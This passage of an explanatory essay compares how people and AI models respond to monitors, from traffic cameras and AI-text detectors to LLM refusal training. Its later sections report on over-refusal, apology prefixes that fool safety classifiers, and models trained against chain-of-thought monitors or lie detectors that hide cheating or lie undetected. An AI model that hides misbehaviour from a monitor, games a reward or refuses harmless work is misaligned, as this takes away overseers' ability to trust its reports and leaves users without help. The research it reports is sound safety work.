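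Cameras reduce red-light running. Gallagher and Fisher cite a study in which observers at eight junctions recorded a 67% fall in violations in the first eight months, and a follow-up in which the rate returned to about its old level within a year of the cameras' removal. But most violations happen just after the light changes, before crossing traffic has started to move, so preventing them may not prevent many collisions.

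Cities also tend to install cameras at junctions that have just had a bad year, where accidents would probably fall anyway. Houston had cameras at 66 junctions until November 2010, when residents narrowly voted to ban them and the city switched them off at once. Studying this removal avoids the problem, because its timing didn't depend on any one junction's accident record.

Gallagher and Fisher used police records from 2003 to 2014 to compare the camera junctions with similar ones that had never had cameras. After the cameras went off, angle crashes rose by 26% and all other crashes fell by 18%. Angle crashes make up about a third of the total at a typical junction, so the two changes roughly cancel out:

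(1/3 × 26%) − (2/3 × 18%) ≈ −3%.

Their direct estimate was also a fall of 3%, too small to distinguish from no change, and they found no significant change in accidents with injuries. A second comparison, with camera junctions in Dallas, gave similar results. Morel (2020), summarizing the published version in *You don't have to put on the red-light cameras*, gives the fall in other crashes as 19% and says the cameras made no difference to safety, even after the researchers allowed for the severity of injuries.

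Most earlier studies had found that cameras reduced accidents, by 10% to 20% according to Morel. One much-cited comparison of cities found 30% more deaths in those without cameras. Gallagher and Fisher's objection about bad years applies to many of the studies of individual junctions. The Houston results are less conclusive about deaths, which are rare enough at 66 junctions that even a sizeable change could go unnoticed. Gallagher still thinks that cameras could help at junctions where angle crashes are frequent year after year, but would rather redesign the junction, for example by building a roundabout.

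### Which studies can tell safer driving from a better score?

Researchers could not have found Houston's trade-off from tickets alone, which made the program look like a great success, or from total accidents alone, which showed no change. They could find it because the police recorded the type of each crash and because someone other than the researchers or the drivers decided when the monitoring stopped. The truck study had a similar advantage in its comparison carriers, but its crash totals cannot show whether tired drivers had fewer crashes while hurried drivers had more.

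The Pennsylvania trial assigned feedback at random, so it could show that feedback caused the better scores, but it did not show that the driving was safer. Insurers could learn more by offering the device to a random half of new customers and comparing the claims of everyone who got the offer, including those who declined it, with the claims of everyone who did not. Differences between drivers who volunteer for monitoring and those who don't would then not bias the comparison.

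If one in five customers accepted monitoring and became 30% safer, claims across everyone offered it would fall by only 6%. At the claim rates Jin and Vasserman report, an insurer would need around 180,000 customers in each group to have a good chance of detecting that, which is feasible for a company with more than a million. Sorting the claims by type of collision would test Consumer Reports' warning. Rear-end collisions would fall among drivers who had started leaving more room, while collisions at junctions would rise among those who had started rolling through stop signs.

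## Do people wrongly flagged by text detectors change how they write?

With text detectors, the hazard is a student handing in a machine's work as their own, and the trigger is some feature of the text. A student who wrote an essay without a chatbot cannot make it any more honest, whereas most drivers can find some way to drive more safely. If software flags the essay as machine-written, the student can only change how the next one looks or prepare to defend it.

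### What do the detectors measure?

Some detectors measure how predictable the writing is. A language model reads the essay and gives each word a probability, based on the words before it. These probabilities determine the text's *perplexity*:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ],

where N is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability of word i. If every word had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Chatbots favour probable words, so their text tends to have low perplexity. So does the prose of people who write plainly or have a small vocabulary, for example because English is their second language.

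The research group Epoch AI describes how three commercial detectors work. GPTZero uses perplexity and *burstiness*, which is how much the predictability varies within a text. Originality.ai and Pangram are classifiers trained on examples, and Pangram does not use perplexity. A trained classifier's triggers are hard to predict because it relies on whatever features happened to separate its training examples.

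In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-written.

The researchers then had ChatGPT rewrite both sets. Richer vocabulary reduced the share of TOEFL essays flagged to 12%, and simpler vocabulary raised the share of American essays flagged to 57%. This is better evidence about the trigger than the first comparison, because the two groups of essays differed in more than their English. The detectors also failed in a second way, since they became much less likely to flag the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT had rewritten them.

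These figures are now mainly of historical interest because most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) also points out that the dataset was small.

### How common are false alarms now?

Two recent tests found far fewer false alarms from commercial detectors. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) used 1,992 passages written before 2020, including news, reviews and extracts from novels. Epoch AI tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages that well-known authors had written before 2022.

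| Detector | Human passages flagged, Jabarian and Imas | Human passages flagged, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| RoBERTa (open-source) | 95% | Not tested |

A detector that raises no false alarms in a test can still make errors. One that wrongly flags 0.6% of human-written passages would have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none in a sample of 495 independent passages. Epoch AI's passages came from only 99 authors, so they provide somewhat less information than 495 independent passages would. Neither test used student essays or compared native with non-native writers.

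*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero and Pangram rarely labeled essays "AI" when applicants had submitted them before ChatGPT existed. But GPTZero's false-alarm rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" and lower-confidence verdicts. The rates were also higher per applicant than per essay, because each applicant submitted several essays.

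At GPTZero's false positive rate of 0.7%, a student who hands in 40 honest essays over a degree has about a 25% chance of being falsely flagged at least once, if the errors are independent. If the errors depend on writing style, most students will never be falsely flagged and a few will be flagged several times.

The largest recent test on non-native writers is *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026), which ran 13 free detectors, but no commercial ones, on researchers' manuscripts. The detectors' false-alarm rates on manuscripts from 2018 to 2022 ranged from 0% to 100%.

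Park and colleagues also compared each manuscript with a version that a native speaker had edited. The edits raised the false-alarm rate of one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25% to 32%, but lowered that of another, MAGE, from 17% to 8%. An honest writer who wants to avoid flags therefore needs to know which detector the reader will use before deciding whether to polish the prose. (One of the authors works for Wordvice, the editing company whose records the study used.)

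### What do honest students say they do?

*Falsely Accused of AI Cheating?*, a guide by Barlow on GPTZero's website, cites a 2026 survey by Studiosity and YouGov in which 75% of students who use AI reported some stress about being wrongly flagged. The figure excludes students who never use AI and does not show whether students changed how they write.

The evidence that honest students change their prose comes from press interviews, often with people who have had a bad experience. NBC News (2026) interviewed ten students and faculty members for *To avoid accusations of AI cheating, college students are turning to AI*. Readers mostly have to take the students' word that they did not use AI.

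Aldan Creo, a Spanish graduate student in California, said a teaching assistant accused him of using AI because he explained his reasoning step by step, as ChatGPT often does. He eventually got his grade corrected. Creo now sometimes leaves misspellings in or uses Spanish sentence structures that are wrong in English, and he runs all his work through a detector before handing it in.

Brittany Carr received failing grades on three assignments at Liberty University in Virginia, including one about her cancer diagnosis, after a detector flagged them. She then ran everything she wrote through Grammarly's detector and rewrote each highlighted passage until the detector classified the whole text as human-written. She said her writing no longer gave insight into anything, and she later left the university.

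Some of these tactics may not work. A misspelled word is improbable, so it should raise perplexity and make a perplexity-based detector less likely to flag the text. Simpler vocabulary should lower perplexity and make a flag more likely, as it did in Liang and colleagues' test. TechSpot's *Students are learning to write for AI detectors, not for humans* reports that students are learning to strip out rich vocabulary because it can look suspicious. Students who do this could write duller essays and be flagged more often.

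Running drafts through a detector gives better feedback, but only about that detector. Kelsey Auman, a recent graduate of the University at Buffalo, told NBC News that she tried several detectors and became more anxious when they also flagged work she had written herself. Professional writers get even less feedback. Johnston (2026) reports in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* that writers who say editors' detectors wrongly flagged them are left wondering what triggered the result.

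Other students keep a record of how they write. LibreTexts' *How can I protect myself against false accusations of using AI?*, a chapter of a college writing textbook, recommends using the version history in Google Docs or Word. Grammarly offers a tool called Authorship that shows which passages a student typed, pasted or generated with AI. The tool's maker told NBC News that users had created up to 5 million reports in a year, most of which they never submitted.

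A record of the writing process reduces the penalty F for a false flag without changing the prose or helping a cheat get past the detector. But it only works if the university accepts it. Carr showed her revision history, including evidence of a handwritten first draft, and the university still told her to take a class on writing with integrity and sign an apology for using AI.

### When avoiding the flag means using AI

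A *humanizer* is software that rewrites text so that detectors are less likely to flag it. Some users told NBC News that they do not otherwise use AI and only want to avoid a false accusation. But the rewritten essay is partly machine-written, so if the course forbids such help, these students have committed the offence that the detector was meant to prevent.

Liang and colleagues warned in 2023 that non-native writers might need to use AI to avoid having their writing look AI-generated. TechSpot describes students who began experimenting with AI tools only after hearing that features such as dashes might trigger a detector, according to their writing instructor, Dadland Maye. In Canadian University Dubai's *Scared of tech?*, the AI lecturer Najla Al Futaisi says that fear of a false accusation can push students towards misconduct. The last two accounts are teachers' observations, and neither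 includes a count of how many honest students turned to AI.

It can also be unclear who counts as honest. Marley Stevens told NBC News that a university in Georgia put her on academic probation in 2023 even though she had used Grammarly only to correct spelling and punctuation. Whether that was a false alarm depends on what the course allowed. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) argues that a detector's single score cannot distinguish text that AI wrote from text that AI helped edit.

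### Cheats can use the same methods

Both honest students and cheats use humanizers. NBC News reported that 43 of these tools had a combined 33.9 million website visits in one month. That is the number of visits, not people, and nobody knows how many of the visitors had written their own essays. Tech Brew notes that some AI companies sell both tools that flag prose and tools that revise it.

The richer vocabulary that protected the TOEFL writers from false flags can also hide real AI text from detectors. In 2023, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT write 31 college application essays, and the detectors flagged up to 100% of them. After ChatGPT rewrote the essays in more literary language, the detectors flagged at most 13%.

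Newer detectors vary in how well they catch AI text that has been reworded to evade them. Jabarian and Imas ran AI-written passages through the humanizer StealthGPT. GPTZero had missed no more than about 3% of the original passages, but it missed around half or more of the rewritten ones in most genres. Originality.ai missed up to 21% of the rewritten passages, depending on the genre and the model that wrote the text, while Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer ones. For a cheat facing GPTZero, h′ in the incentive model was therefore about 0.5 or lower, whereas a cheat facing Pangram had little reason to use StealthGPT.

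Epoch AI gave three AI models five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. A student could do the same with old essays and no special software. Pangram missed 10% of the imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%, although all three detectors had caught almost everything the models wrote from a basic prompt.

Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, released an update in August 2025 to catch text that humanizers have modified. If the update works, it will also catch honest students who used a humanizer to avoid being falsely flagged, and those students will find it harder to prove that they wrote the original.

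### Coded words on TikTok

Some social media users avoid single words instead of a whole style. Many TikTok users believe that the platform removes or hides videos that contain certain words, so they write "seggs" for "sex" or "unalive" for "kill", a coded vocabulary called *algospeak*. The hazard might be a video that encourages suicide, and the trigger might be a word that also appears in videos about preventing it. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) describes users who worry that even "lesbian" is risky and write "le$bean" instead.

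*You Can (Not) Say What You Want*, a 2023 study, is based on interviews with 19 creators who used such codes. One made educational videos about sexual assault and said TikTok had removed a video for harassment because it contained the written word "harassment". The creator said such material stayed up when the word was disguised. Others whispered sensitive words, or added the caption "fake body" to stop the filter from mistaking light clothing for nudity. The researchers recruited people by searching TikTok for coded terms, so the study cannot show how common the practice is.

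Many of the creators had worked out what to avoid by trial and error, which can mislead. Suppose a filter removes 30% of harmless videos at random. A creator who loses a video, respells a word and posts it again will succeed 70% of the time, and may credit the new spelling even though it made no difference. TikTok publishes no list of penalised words that creators could check their beliefs against. One creator, who spoke openly about abortion rights, doubted that the platform was checking for the word that others took care to disguise.

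*They Edited Out her Nip Nops* (2023) found that the codes had spread to contexts with little risk of censorship, where people use them to be creative, to comment on society or to signal their politics. Counting coded words would therefore overstate how many people are trying to avoid a penalty. A companion paper to the interview study reports that algospeak helps creators avoid penalties but often gets in the way of making good videos.

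*You Can (Not) Say What You Want* cites earlier research finding that political extremists and groups that promote eating disorders have used similar codes to escape detection. A sex educator's code has to be easy for viewers to understand, so anyone else can copy it.

Daniel Klug, who co-wrote the interview study, says in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that TikTok soon detects a new spelling and people move to another. Several of the creators he interviewed had noticed this. If the filter starts to penalise "seggs" regardless of context, it will again flag sex education along with harmful content, and the educators will need a new word.

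## Do language models learn to refuse harmful requests or the words around them?

Chatbots can misread an ambiguous word much as TikTok's filters do. A few years ago, some chatbots refused to explain how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a running program, as if the question were about violence. Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, a test for this kind of over-refusal, in 2024. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes the test as having 250 safe prompts worded like unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts. A model can't pass both groups by refusing everything or by answering everything.

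The hazard here is that the model helps someone do harm, and the trigger is whatever in a request makes the model refuse. An over-refusal is a false alarm that the model itself raises. The examples that taught the model to refuse show where its triggers come from.

### What a correct refusal teaches

In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers show a model requests together with the replies they want, and training makes those replies more probable. Harmful requests come with refusals and harmless ones with helpful answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that training minimises as

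loss = α · Σ l(harmful request, refusal) + (1 − α) · Σ l(harmless request, answer),

where l is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired reply, and α sets the weight on refusals. If α is 1, the model learns from refusals alone.

Xue and colleagues give the example of a request for help with a fake testimonial video, in which actors would pose as genuine users of a product. The model should refuse, but the request also contains "can you help me", the making of a video and the endorsement of a product, all of which are harmless. The training loss depends on how probable the refusal is given the whole request, so it doesn't indicate which part made the refusal right. They call harmless wording that becomes linked to refusal in this way a *refusal trigger*.

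A toy model shows how a language model can learn to refuse the words around harmful requests. Suppose it gives each request a refusal score, adding u if the request involves deception and v if it involves a video. Both start at zero. The training examples are all deceptive requests about videos, with a target score of 1. Training raises u and v equally until each is 0.5, so a harmless question about videos now scores 0.5 instead of 0.

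Adding harmless questions about videos, with a target of 0, helps because only u = 1 and v = 0 fit both these and the original examples. Harmless questions about cookery change nothing, because they involve neither feature and already score 0.

### Taking the harm out of the request

Xue and colleagues wanted to find out what a real model had learned from the harmless parts of its training requests. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each request while changing as little else as possible. For example, instructions for breaking into a locked filing cabinet and stealing documents became instructions for opening one and retrieving documents legally. If GPT-4o refused to answer the new version, the researchers repeated the step.

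GPT-4o then reworded each harmless version three times. The first kept the same content, the second could drop one element, and the third could drop several. The third rewording of the filing-cabinet request was only a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office environment.

The main test used a modified version of Meta's Llama 3 that rarely refuses anything. The table gives the share of these harmless requests that it refused.

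| Harmless request | Before training | After training on refusals alone (α = 1) | With general harmless examples mixed in (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training request with the harm removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Same content, reworded | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Up to one element dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several elements dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

A model trained only on refusals may refuse almost anything, so the last column is better evidence than the 100%. Refusals became less common as requests differed more from the training examples. Rewording alone made almost no difference, so the model had apparently linked refusal more to the objects and actions in a request than to its exact wording.

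Llama 2, trained slightly differently, showed a similar decline with mixed data, refusing 67% of the closest requests and 32% of the most distant. But it had refused 22% of the closest and 3% of the most distant before this training, so part of the pattern was already there.

Xue and colleagues also compared Llama 2's internal activations on ordinary questions with its activations on the refusal triggers. The two were more similar for questions the trained model refused than for questions it answered. This fits their explanation, although it is only a correlation.

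### 248 examples against 22,000

Xue and colleagues based their proposed remedy on the same reasoning, turning the refusal triggers into 248 harmless training examples with helpful answers. They compared these with Alpaca, a general collection of about 22,000 harmless examples. The results below are for the modified Llama 3.

| Test | Before safety training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
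|---|---|---|---|
| General questions refused | 5% | 57.22% | 21.11% |
| Grade-school maths questions refused | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| Database (SQL) questions refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Harmless counterparts of harmful requests refused | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| Hard harmless requests that look harmful refused | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
| Successful attacks on the SORRY-Bench test | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |

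The model failed to refuse harmful requests more often with the matched examples than with the general ones, but far less often than before safety training. Xue and colleagues write that their method brought refusals below the starting level, but their figures for this model show refusals still above it in all five harmless tests.

The examples have to match closely to reduce false refusals. Refusals of general questions rose from 21% to 55% when the researchers used the version that could drop one element, and to 60% with the version that could drop several, which is no better than Alpaca's 57%. Successful attacks fell to about 4% with both looser versions, so the closer match led to fewer false refusals but let more attacks succeed.

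The maths result is harder to explain. A child's sum about apples has little in common with a request to steal documents, yet with Alpaca mixed in, the model refused maths questions more often than it refused the triggers (95.75% against 71.4%). Resemblance to harmful requests cannot fully explain this, unless the two tests weighted the data differently. The model may have learned to recognise Alpaca's style and refuse most prompts without it.

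The training method also matters. When Xue and colleagues trained the same model with reinforcement learning, it refused no maths questions with either set of examples. The result for hard lookalike requests varied much less. Across all four combinations of model and method, the models refused 98% to 100% of these requests when trained with Alpaca and 52% to 59% when trained with matched examples. This consistent difference supports the remedy more strongly than the large improvement in maths does.

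*Safety for Whom?* (2026) builds matched examples from 18 hand-picked types of harmless prompt that contain alarming words or topics, including figures of speech, words with two meanings, and violent verbs applied to objects. The wording of the training replies may also matter. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the statement of refusal in a training reply from the explanation that follows, and finds that the statement contributes substantially to false refusals. A model can easily learn to attach a stock apology to surface features of a request, whereas an explanation has to mention what is wrong with the request.

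### How much difference does one word make?

The triggers in Xue and colleagues' experiment were whole requests. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita measured the effect of single words in eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters (*Which Words a Model Fears*, 2026).

In one test, an unrelated word such as "bomb" was added to the end of 130 harmful requests that all eight models had answered. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. In another test, ten strongly affecting words were added to harmless prompts that the model Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. Refusals rose by 37 percentage points more than they did with neutral words.

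The model may still have been responding to the meaning of these prompts. In almost 99% of the refusals, the model replied as if the added word were part of the request. An odd sexual or violent word at the end of a question can reasonably change what the question seems to be about.

Replacing a word avoids most of this difficulty. Zhang and colleagues took harmless prompts that a model refused and swapped one important word for a synonym with no harmful associations. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points across the eight models, while swapping a word that had little influence changed them by at most 2 points. Only language models checked that the synonyms kept the meaning, so some synonyms may have softened the request slightly.

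To compare words across the whole vocabulary, the researchers added either a harm word or a neutral word of similar length ("bomb" or "garden", for example) to the same prompt and took the difference between the model's activations just before it began its reply. Averaged over 96 prompts and 24 word pairs, the differences pointed in a common direction. Adding 1.5 times this average difference to the activations raised refusals by 4 to 39 points, and subtracting it from prompts with a harm word lowered them by 9 to 28. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

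They then measured how far each of 71,583 words moved Qwen3.5-4B in that direction. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crime moved it most towards refusal. Words describing a writing style, such as "poetic" and "whimsical", moved it away. The 24 words that the researchers had expected to be reassuring, including educational and professional ones, did not work, and words suggesting containment raised refusals by 7.5 points. Users trying to avoid a false refusal may therefore be as bad as TikTok creators at guessing which words to use. The rankings differed between models, although 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight.

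Replacing the most influential word with a synonym also reduced refusals of harmful requests, by 8 to 23 points where the researchers could find a suitable replacement. The harmfulness of the replies, as rated by a safety classifier, rose by no more than 0.04. For a quarter of the harmful requests, no harmless-sounding synonym kept the meaning, which gives some protection that a filter based on spelling would lack.

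Zhang and colleagues did not test whether safety training caused this sensitivity to words. Some sensitivity to wording exists before a model is fine-tuned into a chatbot. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* tested Olmo-3-7B without that fine-tuning and supplied the first few characters of its reply. When the reply began with "Okay", the model gave harmful answers to 42.4% of unsafe requests. With two line breaks before "Okay", it did so for 0.2%. Fine-tuning on refusals may therefore build on associations the model already has, as well as create new ones.

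### When an apology passes for safety

Developers often add a separate *safety classifier*, a model that reads a chatbot's reply and judges whether it is harmful. A classifier can also learn a misleading cue from correct labels, but here the cue, refusal wording, can make it miss harmful replies. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined the data used to train several of these classifiers. In one training set, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests were labeled "unharmful". Developers can easily produce such a set by accident, because they collect safe replies from models that refuse and harmful replies from models that don't.

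Even correctly labelled data can lack an important case, replies that apologise and then give the dangerous instructions anyway. Feng and colleagues created such replies by adding a sentence of refusal to harmful ones without changing anything else.

WildGuard-7B, a classifier trained on this set, caught 67% of the harmful replies in one test. Adding "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request" to the start of each reply changed its verdict to "unharmful" for 38% of all the harmful replies, so it would then catch only about 30%. Three control sentences, including one about Paris being the capital of France, together changed only 0.7% of verdicts. "I cannot" alone changed 4.6%, and "fulfill your request" alone changed none.

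A few counterexamples in the training data did not remove the problem. In a second training set, 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.6%) were labeled "harmful". Refusal sentences still changed the verdicts of the two classifiers trained on this set for 16% and 22% of harmful replies, compared with 5% to 6% for the control sentences.

Refusal sentences had much less effect on two classifiers trained on a wider range of safe replies. They changed about 5% of these classifiers' verdicts, hardly more than control sentences did. Developers had expanded the training data with 5,200 replies that offered other help, explained the danger or changed the subject. These classifiers also differed from the rest in other ways, so this comparison alone does not prove that the wider range of replies reduced the effect. Feng and colleagues also reduced the effect in seven affected classifiers by switching off a small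 number of internal components, with almost no change in accuracy on unaltered replies.

The problem also affects research on refusals. Zhang and colleagues rated harmfulness with GuardReasoner-8B, one of the affected classifiers, and may have missed harmful replies that contained an apology. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so they would have treated an apology followed by dangerous instructions as a safe reply. If developers used such a classifier to penalise a chatbot in reinforcement learning, the chatbot could learn to avoid the penalty by apologising first.

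### Correct labels can teach a trigger

Xue and colleagues' training data contained no false alarms. The harmful requests deserved refusals, and nobody penalised the model for answering a harmless one. The model came to refuse harmless requests because wording that is harmless in itself appeared in training only, or almost only, in harmful requests. A monitor that judges every case correctly can therefore still teach a model to avoid a trigger, if those cases include no harmless examples of it.

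For the van's camera, the missing examples would be trips with a long look in the mirror and no flag.

A driver often needs no such examples. Someone fined for phoning in a tunnel knows that the offence was the phone call, even if every fine so far has been for a call in a tunnel. A model being fine-tuned has to infer what the offence is from the examples and its earlier training.

False alarms can still do harm. If developers wrongly paired harmless questions about videos with refusals, training would directly reward the model for refusing them, and matched examples with the right answers would have to overcome that. These experiments did not vary the number of wrong labels, so they cannot show how much harm such errors would do.

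### How often do recent models over-refuse?

Current models refuse far fewer harmless requests than the small models in these experiments. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results for sensitive but harmless requests in seven languages, as well as for harmful ones. Anthropic tested each model without extra instructions through its developer interface (API) and with added safety instructions on the claude.ai website.

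| Model | Harmless requests refused: API | Harmless requests refused: claude.ai | Harmful requests handled safely: API | Harmful requests handled safely: claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |

The website's instructions made every model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. However, a model that refuses fewer harmless requests is not always less safe. On the website, Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 on both measures.

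Through the API, Fable 5.1 had the lowest over-refusal rate but also the lowest safety score. Some of its replies graded unsafe began with a refusal. In one, it declined to give a dose for an injection and then explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic notes that its grading is deliberately strict and that many such replies discouraged drug use.

Smaller models have improved too. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 helped with 98.9% of permitted computer-security requests, up from 88.7% for Haiku 4.5, and refused 84.3% of harmful coding requests, up from 66.6%. If the new model had simply become more wary of security vocabulary, it would have refused more of both. In a test about elections, Haiku 5.5 refused one of 300 legitimate requests.

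The company ran these tests itself, using sensitive subjects, which are not quite the same as harmless requests full of alarming words. A model that scores near zero could still react to triggers missing from the test prompts.

The rates in the table also leave out questions blocked by separate classifiers, because Anthropic ran the tests without them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and expected many false positives. The blocked queries went to a less capable model, and Fable 5's 0.01% does not count the harmless ones. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers raise fewer false alarms than those Fable 5 launched with, but they still block some harmless work.

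## Does training against a detector make a model honest or only undetected?

Anthropic's safety classifiers block some messages between users and a model but don't change the model. Developers can also penalise a model during training whenever a detector flags it. The hazard is then that the model lies or cheats, and the trigger is whatever sets off the detector. Training can reduce the number of flags either by making the model lie or cheat less or by teaching it to do so without setting off the detector.

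### Penalising what the model writes down

Many recent models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they answer. A model about to cheat on a programming task may write its plan there. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that reading this text could be far more effective than monitoring a model's actions and outputs alone.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, made such a monitor part of the reward. When the monitor detected a plan to cheat in the model's reasoning, the model lost reward. The researchers also had a reliable record of whether the model had cheated, but used it only to evaluate the outcome. According to Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, the reasoning changed so that it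 no longer set off the monitor. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, summarise the result as visible evidence disappearing faster than the behaviour.

Suppose, for example, that a model earns a reward of 3 for cheating and 0 for an honest attempt that fails, and the monitor deducts 2 for reasoning that reveals a plan to cheat. The model now earns 1 if it writes down its plan and cheats, but still earns 3 if it cheats without writing the plan down. The penalty gives the model a reason to hide its plan, but no added reason to choose honest work over hidden cheating.

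Models can also leave cheating out of their reasoning without being trained against a monitor. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models on tasks where the reward favoured the wrong behaviour and no monitor affected it. For example, the instructions set a word limit, but only answers that exceeded it were rewarded. By the end of training, the models did the wrong thing in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for models trained on the correct reward. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the cheating responses.

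A model's failure to mention cheating in its reasoning is weak evidence that a penalty taught it to stay silent. To show that the penalty caused the silence, researchers need a comparison model that had the same opportunity to cheat but no monitor.

### An experiment with 65,000 lies

Cundy and Gleave, at the research organisation FAR.AI, studied lying instead of cheating. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. An answer counted as deceptive only if the background information directly contradicted it. In one example, an app has mistakenly recommended unsuitable material to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

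The lie detector was a probe, which the researchers fitted to 5% of the examples. It read the original model's activations, not those of the model in training. The remaining examples went to simulated labellers, who chose between the two answers. Ordinary labellers preferred the lie if they did not know it was one. When the detector flagged an answer, a more expensive reviewer found out the truth. This gave each answer one of three rewards:

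- 2 for a lie that the detector missed
- 1 for the truth
- −1 for a lie that the detector caught

The labellers did not always choose the answer with the higher reward. The probability that they preferred the lie was

P(lie) = exp(R_lie) / [exp(R_lie) + exp(R_truth)],

which is 73% for an undetected lie and about 12% for a detected one (the paper gives the second figure as 5%).

Cundy and Gleave then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on these choices in two ways. In *on-policy* training, the model learns from scores on its own answers. Here it wrote eight answers to each question, and a *reward model*, a second model trained to imitate the labellers, scored them. In *off-policy* training, the model learns directly from the fixed pairs of answers and gets no feedback on its own answers.

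To measure lying independently of the detector, the researchers had GPT-4o judge the trained models' answers. Its judgments matched human judgments 91% of the time. The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on 100 questions.

| Training method | Detector's hit rate | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 95% | 8% |
| On-policy | 57% | 93% |
| Off-policy | About 80% | 15% |

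On-policy training with the best of these detectors made the Llama model more honest than the original, which lied in 22% of its answers. The same method with a poor detector produced a model that lied almost all the time.

The change between these outcomes was abrupt. Lies made up more than 85% of answers once the hit rate fell below about 75%, although the paper also gives the tipping point as 70% and, for the standard reward model, about 60%. With off-policy training, lying instead increased gradually as the hit rate fell, and stayed under 25% at realistic hit rates.

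### Why a 57% hit rate was not enough

If the detector catches a fraction h of lies, the average lie earns

2(1 − h) − h = 2 − 3h.

Telling the truth earns 1, so lying earns more on average only if h is below one third. This is the basic condition for the van driver with b = 1, F = 3 and f = 0. At a hit rate of 57%, the average lie earns only 0.29, so a model that lied without regard to the detector would do better to tell the truth.

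The on-policy model lied anyway because its lies were atypical, and the detector from its own training missed nearly all of them. This means h′, the hit rate that remains after avoidance, was close to zero, so a lie earned nearly 2. This can happen only if the detector's misses follow a pattern, a condition Wong and colleagues tested by comparing random with systematic errors.

Cundy and Gleave think the off-policy model had too little feedback to find such a pattern. Its training data had one lie for each question, whereas on-policy training compared the scores of eight of the model's own answers. But on-policy methods generally produce better models, so switching to off-policy training is not an easy remedy. The dataset didn't measure how helpful the answers were, so the experiment can't show how much quality a developer would give up for the extra honesty.

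### A pull towards an honest starting point

The on-policy method also included KL regularisation, which penalises the model for moving away from the starting model. The starting model here was mostly honest, so the penalty favoured honesty. When the detector's hit rate was about 70%, around 90% of answers were undetected lies if λ, the strength of the penalty, was below 0.05, and raising λ brought lying down towards zero. When the hit rate was about 90%, λ made much less difference.

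The mathematics suggests that the pull has to be quite strong to work alone. If training found the best possible balance between reward and regularisation, it would multiply the odds of an undetected lie, relative to the truth, by

exp[(2 − 1)/λ].

At λ = 1 this factor is 2.7. At λ = 0.1, the usual setting in the experiment, it is about 22,000. If the starting model told a lie once for every 1,000 truthful answers, the lie would then be about 22 times as common as the truth.

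Real training doesn't reach this ideal balance, and it can only favour undetected lies if the reward model recognises them. Cundy and Gleave attribute the model's honesty when the detector's hit rate was 90% to a reward model trained on too few undetected lies to learn what they had in common. In a related test, the reward model recognised about 70% of undetected lies when the hit rate was 60%, but only 35% when it was 88%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that this decline fully explains the sudden change in behaviour.

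If the explanation is right, a better reward model could prevent training from producing an honest model. When the researchers gave the reward model more exact information about the rewards, the detector needed a hit rate of about 75% for training to produce an honest model, up from about 60%.

Larger models might learn from fewer examples in the same way, though detectors also work better on them. The experiment found no clear trend across models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Models of all three sizes rarely lied when the detector's hit rate was above 90%.

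### The price of too few false alarms

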